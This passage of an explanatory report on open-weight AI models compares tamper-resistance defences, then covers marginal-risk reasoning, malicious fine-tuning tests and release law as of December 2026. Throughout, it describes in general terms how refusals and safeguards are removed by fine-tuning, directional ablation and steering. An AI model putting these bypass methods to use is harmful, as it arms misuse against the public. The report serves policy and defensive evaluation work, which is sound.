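| Circuit breaking | manipulative prompts and some use of supplied information | small | fine-tuning on about 400 harmful examples succeeded, as did training on harmless text |
| TAR | little fine-tuning in later tests | less fluent text and weaker unrelated abilities | fine-tuning succeeded in two later studies |
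| Unlearning | standard test questions | possible damage to related harmless knowledge | rewording, 75 steps of fine-tuning and small internal edits each recovered knowledge in some models |
| Filtering | long fine-tuning on the missing topic, but not supplied information | none found outside the topic | 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens did not undo it |
| GRAM | retraining, about as well as filtering | none found in text prediction | retraining on a small amount of malicious data did not undo it |

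The budgets in the last column aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models, data and definitions of success. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation in the field, and offers a common test of 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Still, the gap between a few hundred steps and 10,000 is probably too large for differences between the studies to explain. But the filtered models were small and had no chat training, and even the unfiltered versions scored only about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so it isn't clear that a much more capable model would resist relearning the filtered material for as long.

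## What does this mean for releasing model weights?

No known defence reliably stops people from removing a model's refusals once its weights are public, so a developer who publishes a capable model should expect copies that refuse almost nothing. Whether that makes publishing too dangerous depends partly on what people could do without the model.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of an open release is the harm it adds to what people can already do with closed models, older open models and ordinary sources such as textbooks:

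marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals commit 200 frauds of a certain kind each year. A new open model comes out, and the next year they commit 210, using the model in 150 of them. If nothing else changed, the marginal risk is 10 frauds a year, not 150, because criminals would have committed the other 140 without the model.

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues set out this approach for open models in 2024. They wanted anyone who assesses an open model to name a specific threat, then show how large it already is, how well existing defences work and how much the model adds to it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk as minimal if a model only provides what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

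If developers compare each new model only with the last one, every release can look harmless while the total harm grows. Ten releases that each add 3% to the harm add 34% together (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). Comparing each release with the models available at a fixed earlier date would reveal this growth. When the comparison is with a closed model, the fair baseline is what an attacker can actually get out of it, which may be less than its full abilities because the company that runs it can filter answers and ban accounts.

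Open models have consistently been only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, according to research cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that open models could soon match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) notes that more capable open models give attackers more options outside monitored services.

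Monitoring doesn't stop every attacker, though. Lawfare cites a single hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models, to break into at least 14 companies. Lawfare judged that open models sped up experts' work but could not run a fully automated campaign on request.

Steering changes little for a skilled attacker, who could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, but it lowers the cost and the skill required. People who download an edited copy don't need to know either method. For them, the main effect is that edited copies exist for more models and probably appear sooner after release.

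### Testing a model without its refusals

Many safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. Users can remove these refusals from an open-weight model, so the refusal rate is a poor measure of the risk of deliberate misuse. A more useful test removes the refusals first, as Siu and colleagues did with agents, and then measures how much the model helps with a dangerous task compared with existing tools.

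Testers have to remove refusals without damaging the model's other abilities, because that damage could make the model look less dangerous than it is. Ablation often causes such damage in reasoning models.

Even a clean edit reveals only the abilities a model already has, and an attacker can train it to do more. OpenAI tested for this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call their method malicious fine-tuning. They tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in two fields:

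- For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning while it could browse the web.
- For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. In both fields, OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which it requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly raise what open models can do in biology, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

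This test is much more demanding than counting refusals, and it compares the model with both closed and open alternatives. But OpenAI was testing its own product. The finding that gpt-oss is weaker than o3 also offers only limited reassurance, because OpenAI could monitor how people used o3 but can't monitor downloaded copies of gpt-oss. The result also depends on the training methods of August 2025, and anyone can apply newer methods to the same weights or connect the model to better tools.

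*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* raises a similar concern about the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get around a model's safeguards, and later fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further. The framework recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. A new evaluation can warn defenders and inform decisions about the next release, though the model already released can't be recalled.

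The framework reserves its most intensive testing, including outside audits, for open models that exceed the best closed ones. Few models would qualify while open models trail closed ones by several months. An open model slightly behind the best closed one could still add substantial risk if it gives new abilities to people who can't use a closed model's full abilities.

### The case for open weights

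Most of the research on steering needed open weights. By reading and changing the activations, researchers outside the large AI companies found refusal directions, measured the side effects of steering and discovered that harmless vectors can weaken safeguards. Outsiders can also check whether a safeguard does what its developer claims, as Shone and Dunlap did with unlearning. And they can repeat an experiment years later on the same weights, while a company may change or retire a hosted model.

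Releasing weights also benefits users. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. A small business can build a product without depending on one supplier's prices and rules, and speakers of a language that large developers neglect can train a model for it themselves. In an earlier assessment, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that capable open models probably make it easier to build tools for defending computer systems as well as attacking them.

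Some of these benefits don't require the newest and most capable models. Much of the steering research used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. But results from small models may not hold for large ones, and if only a developer can examine the internals of its most capable model, no one else can check the developer's findings.

The dispute became political in July 2026, when the Trump administration considered restricting open-weight models and Nvidia organised an open letter defending them. According to Masnick (2026), who opposes such restrictions, OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence drew attention. Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, didn't sign but says it opposes a ban. The companies also have commercial reasons for their positions, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and developers of closed models compete with open ones.

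### The case for holding back

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. This favours waiting when there is a good chance of learning something important in the meantime.

Suppose publishing a model now is worth 10 units, but there is a probability p that the tests missed a danger that would do 300 units of harm. The expected value of publishing now is 10 − 300p. Suppose also that running the model as a hosted service for six months would reveal any such danger before it did much harm, but that the delay would reduce the value of a safe release to 8. The developer would then publish only if the model turned out to be safe, so the expected value of waiting is 8(1 − p). Waiting is better if p is above about 0.7%.

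The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the two sides disagree about. The argument for waiting is weaker if hosting the model for six months would reveal little, or if another developer is likely to publish an equivalent model in that time.

There is already evidence that attackers use open models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. In a blog post on 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the NCSC attributed the lower cost and greater speed of attacks largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

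The NCSC also said the attackers weren't exploiting any new weaknesses. Open models seem to have made familiar attacks cheaper and faster, and those attacks can still do a lot of damage to organisations with poor security. But the agency named resellers as another source, so its warning doesn't show how many of the attacks depended on open models. Attackers who lost access to open models might buy stolen access to closed ones.

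### Between open and closed

Developers have options between publishing everything and offering only a chat window. In a staged release, a developer first hosts the model, then shares the weights with vetted researchers, and publishes them only if no serious problem appears. Each stage provides evidence about whether to proceed to the next. The main weakness is that a single leak from the vetted researchers has the same effect as publication.

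Filtering the training data reduces what an editor can recover, at least in the small models that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Filtering is better suited to specialised knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, than to hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

A developer could also keep the weights private but let outside researchers read activations and add steering vectors through a hosted service. This would allow many of the experiments that now require open weights, and the developer could still block misuse. The service would need a separate filter on the steered model's answers, because steering can accidentally make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Researchers would also need the developer's permission, which makes the service less useful for checking the developer itself.

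Lawmakers could instead place duties on companies that build products with open models, such as filtering answers and repeating safety tests after fine-tuning. Some developers already publish companion models for filtering, such as Qwen3Guard. These duties would protect the customers of a bank or a tutoring app, but would do little to stop a criminal with a private copy of the model.

### The law in December 2026

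The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts developers from the documentation duties, but not from the other two, if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use.

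Models with "systemic risk" don't get this exemption. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them, including with simulated attacks. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act doesn't specify that they must test versions of the model whose refusals have been removed.

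The Act also puts little responsibility on someone who removes a model's refusals. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training, and directional ablation uses almost none.

The US Congress has three major AI proposals before it, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

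| Proposal | Who would test models | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | independent organisations | no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | independent organisations | developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | government evaluators inside the companies | binding safety standards, and liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties |

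For open-weight models, the powers that apply before release would matter most. If the MONITOR Act's approval rule covers published weights, it would let the government intervene before the weights are public. The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders could stop a company from hosting a model but couldn't reach copies on private computers. Its liability rule raises the question of whether a developer should be liable for what an edited copy does. The sponsors' statement, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), doesn't mention open weights. None of the bills could prevent a developer in China from publishing a model.

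A separate bill could conflict with open release more directly. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced a proposal that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. No developer can do this to downloaded copies, so a strict version of the rule would prevent the release of those systems' weights. In 2024, the shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047 provoked the same debate about the effect on open-source development (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Legislators narrowed the requirement to copies under the developer's control, but the governor vetoed the bill.

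California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but it doesn't forbid them to publish weights. According to Brookings, a developer must publish a report that includes the results of its catastrophic risk assessments before releasing or modifying a frontier model.
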